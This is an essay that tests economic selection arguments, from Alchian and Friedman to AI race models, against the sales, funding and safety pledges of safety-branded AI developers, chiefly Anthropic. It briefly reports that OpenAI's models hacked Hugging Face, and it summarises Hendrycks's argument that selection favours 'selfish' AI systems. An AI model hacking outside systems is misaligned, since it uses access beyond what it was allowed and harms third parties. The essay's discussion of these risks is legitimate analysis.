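# Commercial performance of safety-branded AI developers as a test of selection arguments

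## The argument that competition weeds out careful AI developers

Some AI companies cite their concern for safety as a reason to buy from them, invest in them or work for them. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, is the best known of these safety-branded developers. Safety work takes money and time, and rivals are free to spend less of both. A selection argument is the claim that competition removes firms or practices that bear costs their rivals avoid, whatever anyone intends. For AI, it implies that a developer that spends on safety will eventually lose ground to one that does not, or will stop spending on it.

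Economists developed the reasoning behind this argument, and identified most of its weaknesses, in a dispute about profit that began in 1950. Writers on AI risk adopted it in the 2010s, when AI developers had little commercial record to compare it with. That has changed since 2023, and people on both sides now cite sales figures.

### Selection by profit

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Armen Alchian (1950) considered how managers choose under uncertainty. Each action open to a manager has a range of possible results, and the ranges overlap. "Maximise profit" is therefore useless as an instruction, because nobody can tell beforehand which action will turn out best. Alchian proposed studying the market instead of the manager. Firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whether the survivors reasoned well, copied another firm or got lucky.

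Alchian compared surviving firms to travellers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the cars on that road are still moving, and an onlooker would wrongly credit their drivers with foresight. Alchian was equally wary of treating a firm's long survival as evidence of skill. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, each pair stopping when its players draw level. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm's age therefore supports no inference about its skill until we know how many firms started, so the safety-branded developers that failed count as evidence alongside Anthropic.

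In Alchian's version, a firm needs only to do better than its actual competitors, so a developer with heavy safety costs can survive if its rivals waste as much on something else. Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion in his 1953 essay on economic method. He argued that firms whose behaviour happens to match the informed pursuit of maximum returns prosper and expand, while other firms lose resources and can survive only on outside money. He concluded that economists may treat firms as if they maximised profit. On his version, safety spending that brings in nothing eventually drives a developer out of business. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017), the introduction to a journal issue on evolutionary theories of the firm, notes that Alchian's claim is much milder, because he expects selection to favour firms that are better than their rivals, while Friedman expects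 it to favour optimal ones.

Sidney Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, checked Friedman's claim by building simple models of an industry in which firms follow rules and the market selects among them. Winter (2016) later reported, in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, that whether Friedman's conclusion held depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. In *Competition and Selection*, Winter (1987) wrote that the survival claim had mostly served economists as a "crutch" for theories they already held.

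*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), a survey of the later literature, illustrates those assumptions. In a model that Winter built with Richard Nelson, profit maximisers take over because they have the most earnings to reinvest and so grow fastest. But that model assumes that prices are fixed and that every firm has the same technology. When Blume and Easley let prices respond to what firms do, a firm's profitability depends on which other firms are in the market and how large they are. The process may then never settle, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

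Another difficulty is that selection is slow. Firms take years to found, change and fail, so the industry at any given date may be far from the one that selection would eventually produce. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes simulations by Carroll and Harrison in which competition takes a very long time to sort strong strategies from weak ones, and a weak strategy with an early foothold often keeps it. Costly traits can also spread because they occur in the same organisation as useful ones. An AI developer with an excellent coding product might use its revenue to fund an expensive testing programme for years. The developer's growth would then show that it could afford the programme, but not whether customers wanted it.

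Friedman's remark about outside money also fits AI awkwardly, since the leading developers have depended heavily on investors. Friedman assumed that investors back the firms that maximise profit. In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) modelled firms that raise money from investors. An entrepreneur raises capital, earns a random income and decides how much to pay out, and the firm fails if its capital runs out. An entrepreneur who maximises the expected value of payouts keeps capital only up to a fixed ceiling, because beyond it a dollar is worth more to the owner paid out than kept in the firm. With its reserves capped, the firm is certain to meet a run of losses that uses them up. A firm that pays out less can build reserves without limit and has some chance of surviving forever. Such firms can also raise money if firms differ enough and the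 going rate of return is below the best that any firm could offer. After a long time, practically all the surviving firms are ones that did not maximise profit.

This result is only limited reassurance for careful AI developers, because the firms that outlive profit maximisers in the model do so by hoarding cash, and safety spending uses cash up. The point about funding still applies to them. Investors in a competitive market can finance a firm that gives up some profit, provided its return still meets the going rate.

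### The argument applied to AI

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman gave the AI version of the argument a mathematical form in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, *n* teams race to build the first transformative AI system. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's *s* is the probability that its system causes no disaster. Enmity (*e*) measures how much teams mind losing. At 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

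When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, being slightly safer helps a team in the one race out of *n* that it wins. It also lowers the team's chance of winning, at a rate of 1/μ, and each lost victory reduces its payoff by *es*. These effects balance at *s* = μ/(*ne*), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. With μ and *e* both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half and five teams choose one fifth, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent. If μ is 5 instead, so that capability counts for five times as much, five teams choose full safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities.

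This model has a single race for one prize, in which teams sell nothing and safety has no commercial value by assumption. It explains why a team would choose to cut precautions, but not what happens when cautious and incautious firms compete for customers year after year.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield expected competing AI developers to underinvest in safety. They observed that firms in most industries have selfish reasons to make safe products, because customers avoid dangerous goods, courts award damages and regulators set standards. These pressures may be weak in AI, where buyers struggle to judge a system's safety and some of the harm falls on people who never bought it. Each developer might then prefer an industry in which everyone invests in safety, but still gain by investing less than the others.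 They did not claim that competition must drive careful firms out of business, and they thought cooperation more likely where firms trust one another, lose little if a rival cheats and gain little by cheating themselves.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied the argument to AI systems rather than the companies that build them. He argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection operates wherever things vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread, and that AI systems meet these conditions. He expected companies under competitive pressure to copy and extend whichever systems do best. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the case, expects this process to favour "selfish" traits, meaning traits that expand the influence of AI systems at people's expense. The systems need no motive for this to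 happen, just as Alchian's drivers needed no foresight. One example is an AI that helps to develop more intelligent successors that are harder for people to interpret.

Commercial results bear on Hendrycks's version only indirectly. A safety-branded developer could win the whole market by selling systems with exactly the traits he fears, and its revenue would look like a victory for care. The version that company accounts can test is about developers, and it runs roughly as follows:

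1. Building an AI system safely costs more, takes longer or yields a less capable product than building it by the cheapest route.
2. Customers, investors and recruits do not make up the difference to the developer who bears it.
3. At least one capable rival declines to bear it, and no law or agreement compels that rival to.
4. The careful developer therefore earns less or advances more slowly than this rival.
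5. Developers that earn less or advance more slowly lose customers, capital and staff, unless they copy the rivals who are beating them.
6. So careful developers shrink or fail, or they survive by giving up the care that costs them most.

The economists object mainly to the fifth step, where a disadvantage leads to decline. Winter and his successors showed that this can take a long time and sometimes never happens. AI developers disagree more about whether anyone pays for safety and whether rivals can resist adopting it.

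### The alignment tax and costly care

The opening premise refers to what is known as the alignment tax, which is the extra expense, delay or lost capability that comes from building an AI system safely rather than in the cheapest way. Paul Christiano, a researcher who led work on alignment at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center, made the term central to a 2019 talk, *Current Work in AI Alignment*. He said researchers can reduce the tax by finding safe methods that perform nearly as well as unsafe ones, or people can get developers to bear it through persuasion, agreement or law. If the tax were zero, building safely would not put developers at a disadvantage, and the selection argument would not apply.

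Some safety work puts a developer at little competitive disadvantage, or even gives it an advantage. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on people's judgements of the models' answers. Human raters preferred the output of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The training somewhat reduced performance on standard language tests, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues called an alignment tax and partly recovered. But the method made models easier to sell, and any profit-seeking developer would have adopted it.

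A successful firm that does only this sort of safety work is no evidence against the selection argument. The argument is about costly care, meaning safety measures that lower a developer's revenue, raise its costs or delay its products. Examples include refusing a profitable class of customer, or holding back a finished model for another month of tests when customers would have bought it that month. "Costly" refers to the direct effect of the measure. A firm may recover some of the money through its reputation, and whether it does is a large part of the dispute.

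Competition can remove costly care in two ways. The first is selection among firms, in which careful firms shrink or fail while careless ones grow. Alchian's example was a rise in wages. Even if no employer changes its workforce, the firms that happen to use less labour have lower costs and survive more often, so the industry as a whole comes to use less labour. The second is selection among practices, in which firms survive but drop the safety practices that cost them most. Alchian's account also allows for this, since he wrote that imitation is the economic counterpart of heredity and that managers who cannot work out the best policy copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common.

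Suppose that one developer tests each new model for twelve weeks and another, with equal sales, tests for two. The industry average, weighted by sales, is seven weeks. If the careful developer's share of sales falls from 50 to 10 per cent, the average drops to three weeks, even though neither firm has changed how long it tests. The average also drops to three if the shares stay equal and the careful developer cuts its testing to four weeks. Sales figures would show only the first change, so someone who looked at revenue alone would mistake the second for evidence that careful developers survive competition.

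### The race to the top

Anthropic's existence depends on rejecting the selection argument, or at least its conclusion. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) explained why an organisation worried about AI would build advanced models itself. It argued that some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability and that some safety methods work only on large models, so researchers who stay well behind the frontier risk studying the wrong systems. Anthropic conceded that this work might speed up the arrival of the technology it feared. Because frontier models are very expensive to train, an argument for a private company to do safety research at the frontier is also an argument for it to raise capital and sell products, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in making it.

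A stronger claim is that a successful careful firm pushes its rivals to copy its safety practices. Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have called this a "race to the top" since 2023. That year, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied required safeguards to the capabilities of its models. The company said it hoped other developers would adopt similar policies and that competition would then reward solving safety problems. On this account, customers and recruits come to expect the careful firm's standards, which puts developers without them at a disadvantage.

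This applies Alchian's account of imitation in the opposite direction, and it has the weakness he identified. Firms imitate what they believe made the leader successful, but they can be wrong or selective. Rivals who envied Anthropic's sales might copy its coding tools but not its testing rules. They might also publish a policy that resembles Anthropic's but doesn't constrain them.

The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also suggests that a safety-minded developer can reduce safety simply by entering the race. With μ and *e* at 1 and no team informed about capabilities, adding a fifth team lowers every team's safety level from a quarter to a fifth, whatever its founders intend. Anthropic's defenders can correctly answer that the model does not allow one team to change what the others want or what buyers demand, but their case then depends on evidence that such a change has taken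 place.

Both sides therefore use commercial results as evidence. People who accept the selection argument expect careful developers to lose sales, funding and staff, so they cite failed firms and abandoned safety pledges. People who believe in a race to the top need a careful developer to do well, because rivals won't copy a failing firm and a firm with little revenue cannot stay at the frontier for long. They mainly cite Anthropic's growth.

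The same growth has several possible explanations, though. Customers may have paid for safety. They may have paid for a product that was good enough to succeed despite what the developer gave up for safety. Or the company may have grown because it had quietly stopped giving up much for safety, in which case its revenue would support the selection argument. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a record of what the developer was giving up for safety when it earned the money.

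## What the argument predicts, and what sales figures can test

One way to separate the effect of care from everything else that moves sales is to write a firm's yearly growth as a sum:

*g* = *q* + *k* + *b* − *c* + *e*

Here *q* is growth from the quality of the firm's products, and *k* is growth from its access to capital and compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models). The commercial benefit of care, *b*, includes the extra customers, investors and recruits it attracts, and *c* is the cost of care. Luck, *e*, covers the rest, such as a rival's failed launch or a large customer's bankruptcy.

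Each term is in points of log growth, meaning 100 times the change in the natural logarithm of revenue. The effects of separate causes on revenue multiply, but in logarithms they can be added. Small amounts are close to ordinary percentages, so a cost of 5 points leaves revenue about 5 per cent lower after a year than it would otherwise have been. Large amounts differ widely from percentages, since 69 points double a firm's revenue and 230 points multiply it by ten.

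The terms must not overlap. A developer that delays a model for more tests sells an older and weaker product in the meantime. That loss of quality belongs in *c* because caution caused it. Money from investors who admire the firm's caution belongs in *b*, although it arrives as capital. Work that any profit-seeking developer would do because it improves the product belongs in *q*, even if the firm calls it safety.

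The rule about quality applies to Anthropic's main commercial argument. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Dario Amodei told Fortune that the company's success follows from its goal of building safe AI, because businesses want models that are easy to control and understand. If businesses do want such models, a developer with no interest in safety would build them too. Amodei could therefore be right about what businesses want, and *b* could still be zero for the safety measures that require Anthropic to give something up.

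Before selling shares to the public in 2026, Anthropic had to describe its business in a Form S-1, the registration document that companies file with the US securities regulator. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, reported on a draft in which the company called reliable and secure AI a collective responsibility and said that "the market will reward it", but also called the returns on its safety investments unclear. Neither statement is a measurement, because companies use these documents both to attract buyers and to protect themselves from lawsuits.

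Wang and Soni also reported that safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July. This share is the closest published substitute for *c*, but it does not measure how much faster revenue would have grown if the company had used that computing power for something else.

### Punished, tolerated or rewarded

The dispute is about *b* − *c*, the net effect of care on growth. Market selection works against care if *b* − *c* is clearly negative, favours it if *b* − *c* is clearly positive, and is roughly neutral if the difference is too small to change a firm's position over the years in question. Any cut-off is a convention, but one percentage point of growth a year in either direction is reasonable. Over ten years, that difference would move a firm with half of a two-firm market to 47.5 or 52.5 per cent.

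"Punish", "tolerate" and "reward" describe how the market responds to care, not how the firm fares overall. Choosing between them requires a precise estimate of *b* − *c*. If the available figures are accurate only to within 20 points, an estimate of zero is compatible with all three, and it would be wrong to report that the market tolerates care.

The selection argument depends on careful AI developers doing worse commercially than their rivals, while a race to the top depends on them doing better, at least once customers have come to expect care. Evidence that care neither helps nor hurts sales would count against both, because careful firms would survive but their rivals would have no commercial reason to copy them.

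### From growth rates to market shares

A firm gains market share when it grows faster than its rivals. In a market with two firms, the careful firm's share, *x*, changes at the rate *x*(1 − *x*) times the gap between the two firms' growth rates. Biologists and economists call this the replicator equation, and *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) applies it to two kinds of trader.

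*Evolutionary Model of a Anonymous Consumer Durable Market* (2013) derives the equation's solution for competing products when the gap is constant. The logarithm of the ratio between the two shares changes by the same amount every year. Anything that raises both firms' growth equally has no effect on this ratio.

The numbers in the following example are invented for illustration. Two developers start with equal shares and have the same access to capital and the same luck, but care lowers one developer's log growth by a net 5 points a year. In half of the cases, the careful developer also has a better product, which adds 30 points a year.

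| Careful firm's position | Share after 3 years | Share after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Equal quality, no cost of care | 50% | 50% |
| Equal quality, care costs 5 points a year | 46% | 38% |
| 30-point quality advantage, no cost of care | 71% | 95% |
| 30-point quality advantage, care costs 5 points a year | 68% | 92% |

The second row can be checked by multiplying the 5-point gap by three years, which gives 15 points, or 0.15. The careful firm's sales are then *e*^−0.15 (where *e* is the base of natural logarithms), or 86 per cent, of its rival's. That gives it 46 per cent of the two firms' combined sales.

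The firm in the last row has won the market by any ordinary standard, with a 68 per cent share, even though its care put it at a disadvantage every year. Without that care, its share would have been three points higher. Someone who saw only the final share might wrongly conclude that safety attracts customers. Likewise, a careful developer with a poor product would fail, and people would wrongly blame its caution.

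Care sets this firm back by the same amount every year, but some measures set a firm back only once. Anthropic delayed pre-training (the long first stage of training) for a new model by more than a month while it improved its defences against theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*. Suppose two equal firms are each growing by 240 points a year and a delay sets one firm's entire revenue path back by a month. Its revenue on any later date is then 20 points lower than it would have been, and its share drops to about 45 per cent and stays there. The real effect of a pre-training delay could be smaller, since the company goes on selling its existing models. But Anthropic depends heavily on new ones. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in over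 80 per cent of its revenue in the latest quarter.

### Why total revenue reveals so little about care

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO*. It grew by about 224 log points in 2024 and 248 in 2025. If care had reduced growth in 2025 by 5 log points, revenue would otherwise have been about $4.83 billion. Nobody could detect that $240 million difference from the total alone.

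Luck alone can have an effect of this size. *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, by Muppidi and Hirsch, reports that five customers supplied roughly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If those customers were equally large, losing one would cost the company about 5% of its revenue, as much as a full year of care costs the firm in the example.

Anthropic's revenue rose by 45 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, after rising by 145 per cent in the second. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, pointed out that users disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models and that OpenAI's new model, Astra, was impressive. He also mentioned customers' objections to a safety rule about keeping their data, and a claim by others that demand is seasonally weak in those months. The slowdown may therefore reflect the quality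 of Anthropic's models, the quality of a rival's, sales lost because of the safety rule, and the season, and one growth figure cannot show how much each contributed.

Researchers who study corporate social responsibility have met the same difficulty. They often compare companies' profits with scores for social conduct. McWilliams and Siegel (2000), in *Corporate social responsibility and financial performance*, found that such studies made responsibility look more profitable than it was because they left out spending on research and development, which also improves a company's performance. Once McWilliams and Siegel included this spending, responsibility had a neutral effect. Anthropic is an extreme case of a firm that can distort such a comparison, because it sells highly capable models and also advertises its caution.

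### What would isolate the effect of care

An analyst can learn more from a decision with a known date, because the firm's sales just before the decision suggest what sales would have been without it. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) studied three model releases by Anthropic and Google this way, using three months of daily data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models. Customers adopted improved models quickly, and demand settled within a few weeks. A safety measure that changes what customers can buy might have a similarly visible effect on sales. However, OpenRouter covers only part of the market, and its traffic comes disproportionately from programming and role-playing apps, so its data would miss many of the large companies that care about safety or privacy.

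Anthropic's data-retention rule is a promising case. When the company launched its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026, it said it would keep prompts and responses for 30 days to check for misuse. The rule did not cover its latest Opus model. Business customers objected, and in August OpenAI announced that it would offer service with no retention, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. On 1 September, Anthropic announced a replacement under which customers would control the stored data. Someone with Anthropic's customer records could therefore check whether privacy-conscious clients chose Opus over Fable, and whether they moved to OpenAI in August.

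Even here, other events make the obvious comparisons unreliable. In June, the US Department of Commerce restricted exports of the same two models, and Anthropic temporarily disabled them for every customer, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the company then announced its replacement rule on the day it launched Fable 5.1. If Fable's sales rose in September, the cause could be the new rule or the new model.

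Firms also choose when to be careful. A developer may adopt an expensive measure in a good year and abandon it in a bad one, in which case sales determine care rather than the reverse. This is less of a problem when outsiders choose the timing for their own reasons. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on military use of its models, the president ordered federal agencies to stop using them and the Department of Defense designated the company a supply-chain risk. Researchers could compare sales before and after that date, but any change would reflect the government's penalties for the refusal and other customers' reactions to a political fight, and would not show how an ordinary buyer values the restrictions.

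Comparing a firm with a similar rival helps to separate the effect of a measure from changes that affect the whole market. Suppose a careful firm's growth falls from 40 to 30 points a quarter after it adopts a measure, while the growth of a similar rival without the measure falls from 40 to 35. The careful firm would probably have lost 5 points anyway, so the estimated effect of the measure is the other 5.

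This calculation works only if the rival's own practices and products stayed much the same. OpenAI is the natural comparison for Anthropic, but it also paused some training in 2026, after its models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Comparing the two companies' sales would therefore show the effect of the difference between their precautions, not the effect of taking precautions at all. Customers who leave Anthropic may also go to OpenAI, which would widen the gap in sales by more than Anthropic's loss. *Demand for LLMs* found that releases varied in how much they took usage from existing models and how much they expanded the market, so an analyst cannot correct for this switching by a fixed amount.

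The most direct evidence would come from customers choosing between products that are alike in ability, price and availability but differ in how much care their developers took over safety. The products have to be very closely matched. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter traffic, found that a 10 per cent lower price went with only about 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more usage. Taken literally, this would mean that a careful developer could add the cost of safety to its prices and lose almost no customers. But the study compared different models, and better models tend to cost more, so quality can hide the effect of price. It also found that the traffic included separate markets. Claude Sonnet 4 cost about $1.94 per million tokens (the small units of text in which developers price their models), against 15 cents for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and customers used both heavily. Few of them can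 have been choosing between the two because of their makers' safety records.

The result also depends on how long the comparison runs. A delay or a refused contract reduces sales at once, whereas a reputation for care may take years to attract customers. A comparison over a few weeks will therefore capture most of *c* but little of *b*, which biases it towards finding that the market punishes care. A comparison over several years gives *b* time to appear, but product quality will have changed so much by then that the McWilliams and Siegel problem returns. Long-run studies also need to include developers that failed, or survivorship bias will make care look commercially safer than it was.

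### How growth and capital delay selection

The selection argument does not predict when careful firms will start to suffer, and the damage is hard to see in a booming market. A firm's revenue growth is its market's growth plus the growth of its share, a decomposition that *Levels of structural change* (2020) sets out in a study of Chinese industry. If the market for the two equal-quality firms in the earlier example grows by 100 log points a year, the careful firm's revenue grows more than eighteenfold in three years, even though its share falls from 50 to 46 per cent. If the market did not grow, the same loss of share would cut the firm's revenue by about 7.5 per cent, and its managers would be under pressure to find savings.

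Market growth here postpones the harm from losing share but does not slow the loss itself. With a 5-point disadvantage, the careful firm's revenue starts to shrink only when market growth drops below a threshold between 2.5% and 5% a year, depending on how much share the firm has already lost. The main exception is the cost of staying at the frontier. If the price of training a competitive model rises along with the market, a firm may no longer be able to afford one even while its sales are growing.

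Capital also delays selection, because a firm whose reserves far exceed its annual losses can keep an unpopular safety measure for a long time. Muppidi and Hirsch reported that Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and readily available investments at the end of June 2026. Its operating loss in 2025 was $8.06 billion, so the money would have covered 16 years of losses at that rate.

Anthropic's other shareholders would also find it hard to overrule the founders. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, a US company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The founders' joint company is to have 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters. Investors who dislike the cost of being careful can still sell their shares or refuse to buy more, which would matter if the company needed new money.

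Muppidi and Hirsch put the possible total of Anthropic's contracts for computing power and other infrastructure at $807 billion. Anthropic could cancel some of these, but it must pay for others whether or not it uses the capacity. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* reports that the company warned its growth was likely to slow, possibly sharply. With such large fixed payments, a modest shortfall in sales could become a serious loss, and selection that had seemed absent for years could take effect quickly.

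In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) proposed that investors test whether the people with authority to pause a release keep that authority after the company misses a revenue target. The result would be better evidence than anything Anthropic did while its revenue was growing tenfold a year.

### Changes in practice that revenue hides

The examples so far assume that the careful firm keeps its expensive safety measure. If it drops the measure, *c* falls and its growth rises. In the example with the better product, a firm that drops the measure after the first year ends the third year with 70 per cent of the market instead of 68. Selection among practices has then eliminated the safety measure, but the only sign of this in the firm's accounts is a slightly better result.

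Anthropic made a change of this kind in February 2026, when it removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy the commitment to pause development if its safeguards did not keep up with its models, as techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts. It raised $30 billion the same month. We can't tell from its revenue or valuation whether competition led it to drop the pledge. The relevant evidence is the text of the policy before and after the change, along with the company's reasons. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, gave one when he questioned whether it made sense for a single company to make commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

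Sales figures also cannot show the effect of measures that no firm was willing to take. Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic would not slow frontier development on its own and wanted the whole industry to slow down. If a developer avoids a long pause because it expects to lose customers, competition has shaped its conduct, but the sales data contain no pause to study. The measures firms did take are mostly ones that some firm believed it could afford, so their average cost will understate the cost of fuller precautions.

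### What would count against each claim

A developer would provide strong evidence against the selection argument if it kept a safety measure with a documented cost and held its market share against rivals that offered products of similar quality without the measure. The evidence would be strongest if this happened during a period of slow growth and scarce capital. It would also count against the argument if customers choosing between otherwise similar products paid enough extra to cover the measure's cost, or if rivals adopted an expensive measure when no law required it.

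Sales figures can test the selection argument only if its proponents say how fast a safety-branded firm should decline, or by when. If such a firm starts with half the market and grows 5 percentage points a year more slowly than an otherwise equal rival, it still has 46 per cent after three years. The absence of a visible decline between 2023 and 2026 is therefore weak evidence against a gap of that size. It is good evidence against a much larger one, since a gap of 50 points a year would leave the firm with 18 per cent.

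The race-to-the-top claim would be doubtful if customers chose cheaper or less restricted rivals whenever products were otherwise similar. It would also be doubtful if the careful firm prospered for years while rivals copied its documents but not its practices, or if the firm dropped the practices that others were supposed to copy.

The race-to-the-top argument also requires that competition cause the imitation. Other developers published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, but *Two Anthropics* (2026) points out that shared pressure from regulators could explain the resemblance. Speed also matters, and *Don't rely on a race to the top* notes that Meta's framework came 17 months after Anthropic's. It also argues that competitive pressure to be safer does not ensure that every developer becomes safe enough. The strongest evidence for a race to the top would be a rival adopting a costly practice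 before any law required it and after losing business for lack of it.

Successful imitation would also change the sales figures. In *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, the advantage of one kind of trader shrinks as that kind becomes more common, and both kinds can survive together. Care might work similarly if customers value it mainly as a way to tell developers apart. Suppose its net effect is 6 points a year when hardly any developers practise it, and falls by 1 point for every tenth of the market that careful firms hold. The effect reaches zero when they hold 60 per cent, and the remaining developers then have no commercial reason to become careful.

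Supporters of the race to the top expect customers' standards to rise as more developers take care over safety. Even if that happens, the firm that was careful first would lose its advantage once its rivals had caught up. A shrinking premium for Anthropic could therefore mean either that customers had stopped valuing safety or that its rivals had begun to provide it, and telling which would require a record of the rivals' practices.

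## Which developers sold themselves on safety, and what became of them

Counting the safety-branded developers that failed alongside Anthropic takes a list based on what each one said before anyone knew how it would do. A developer belongs on the list if it meets three conditions:

1. It set out to build general-purpose AI systems itself.
2. At its founding, or while it was still unproven, it gave safety as a reason to fund it, join it or buy from it.
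3. It started before 2025, so it has had some time to show a result.

A developer's later conduct doesn't affect whether it belongs on the list. Developers that abandoned their safety promises stay on it because the selection argument predicts such cases.

The first condition rules out Aligned AI. Stuart Armstrong, who helped devise the race model, co-founded it to work on safety methods. The third condition rules out LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025, and Thinking Machines Lab, the company of OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. Her company would also have trouble meeting the second condition, because Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* describes its aim as AI that extends human will and judgement.

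Six developers remain, though two of them qualify only on a generous reading. The last three rows of the table describe rivals that did not make safety their selling point.

| Developer | Early pitch | Main early finance | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind (2010) | General AI, with a safety board as a condition of its sale | Private investors, then Google | Absorbed, and building Google's main models |
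| OpenAI (2015) | AI for everyone's benefit, free from the need for profit | Donors | Leading |
| Anthropic (2021) | Large models from a team that put safety first | Private investors | Leading |
| Conjecture (2022) | Research on alignment | Private investors, on a small scale | Marginal |
| Inflection (2022) | A kind and safe personal assistant | Private investors, including Microsoft | Absorbed in all but name |
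| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | A single product, safe superintelligence | Venture capital, later Nvidia | Funded without a product |
| *xAI (2023)* | Truth-seeking AI with fewer restrictions | Elon Musk and private investors | Part of SpaceX |
| *Meta* | Models free to download | Advertising revenue | Profitable, but behind the leaders in AI |
| *DeepSeek (2023)* | Cheap models, free to download | A Chinese hedge fund | Independent, behind the leaders |

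### How the six began

OpenAI qualifies partly because of the word "safely" in its launch statement. Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) reproduced the statement, in which the founders said AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words that week. The copy on the company's website, OpenAI (2015), now reads "as possible", without "safely". That copy gives less reason to include OpenAI under the second condition, so it matters to use texts from the time.

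The rest of OpenAI's founding statement supports including the company anyway. The founders wrote that human-level AI could do damage on a scale that was hard to imagine if people built or used it incorrectly. They wanted a leading institution that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests, and they hoped this would attract the best researchers. Backers including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business committed $1 billion. OpenAI still presents itself as cautious. In *People must remain in control of the future*, it said its September 2026 pause in training its most capable models had "a real competitive cost".

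DeepMind has a weaker claim to having sold itself on safety. Thiel, who supplied £1.4 million of the first £2 million it raised, was evidently not investing for the sake of caution. *DeepMind and Google* recounts a 2009 talk in which he said his biggest fear was that the Singularity, the point at which machines outstrip people, would take too long to arrive. Safety became part of the deal when DeepMind sold itself to Google in 2014. Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Google's founders had competed to buy the company, which sold for $650 million although it had done nothing of note, according to The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*.

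When Google bought DeepMind, it agreed to set up an ethics and safety board. Three years later, according to Oxford Martin School's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*, outsiders still could not find out what had become of it. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* argues that Google has since broken a condition DeepMind's founder set for the sale by letting the US military use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons. DeepMind's researchers reached the front of the industry, but there is little sign that Google kept to the safety terms.

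Anthropic is a much clearer case. Dario Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020, and 14 other researchers eventually followed. Guo, Ao and colleagues, in *Anthropic*, quote his account of two beliefs that united the group. The first was that models would keep improving, almost without limit, as developers put more computing power into them. The second was that more computing power would not give the models good values, so alignment needed separate work. Only the second belief is about safety. The first was a commercially valuable forecast, and a developer who held it in 2021 would have profited from it just as much without caring about safety.

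Connor Leahy and his co-founders launched Conjecture in London in 2022 as an alignment company that would fund its research by selling products. One of its main ideas was Cognitive Emulation, a design that Singh describes as limiting what AI systems can do and making them reason in ways people can understand and control. Conjecture never released a frontier model. Leahy stopped running the company in 2026, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, and is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence.

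Inflection is the weakest entry on this list. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started it in 2022 with Reid Hoffman and Karén Simonyan, and its first announcements were mostly about letting people talk to computers in ordinary language. It belongs here, if at all, because it became a public benefit corporation and promoted its chatbot, Pi, as kind and safe. Suleyman's history also supports including it. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about a recent history of DeepMind, describes him as the DeepMind leader most eager to make Google accept a safety board. In March 2024, Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's staff, and paid Inflection about $650 million, largely for a licence to its models. The remaining company turned to selling software to businesses.

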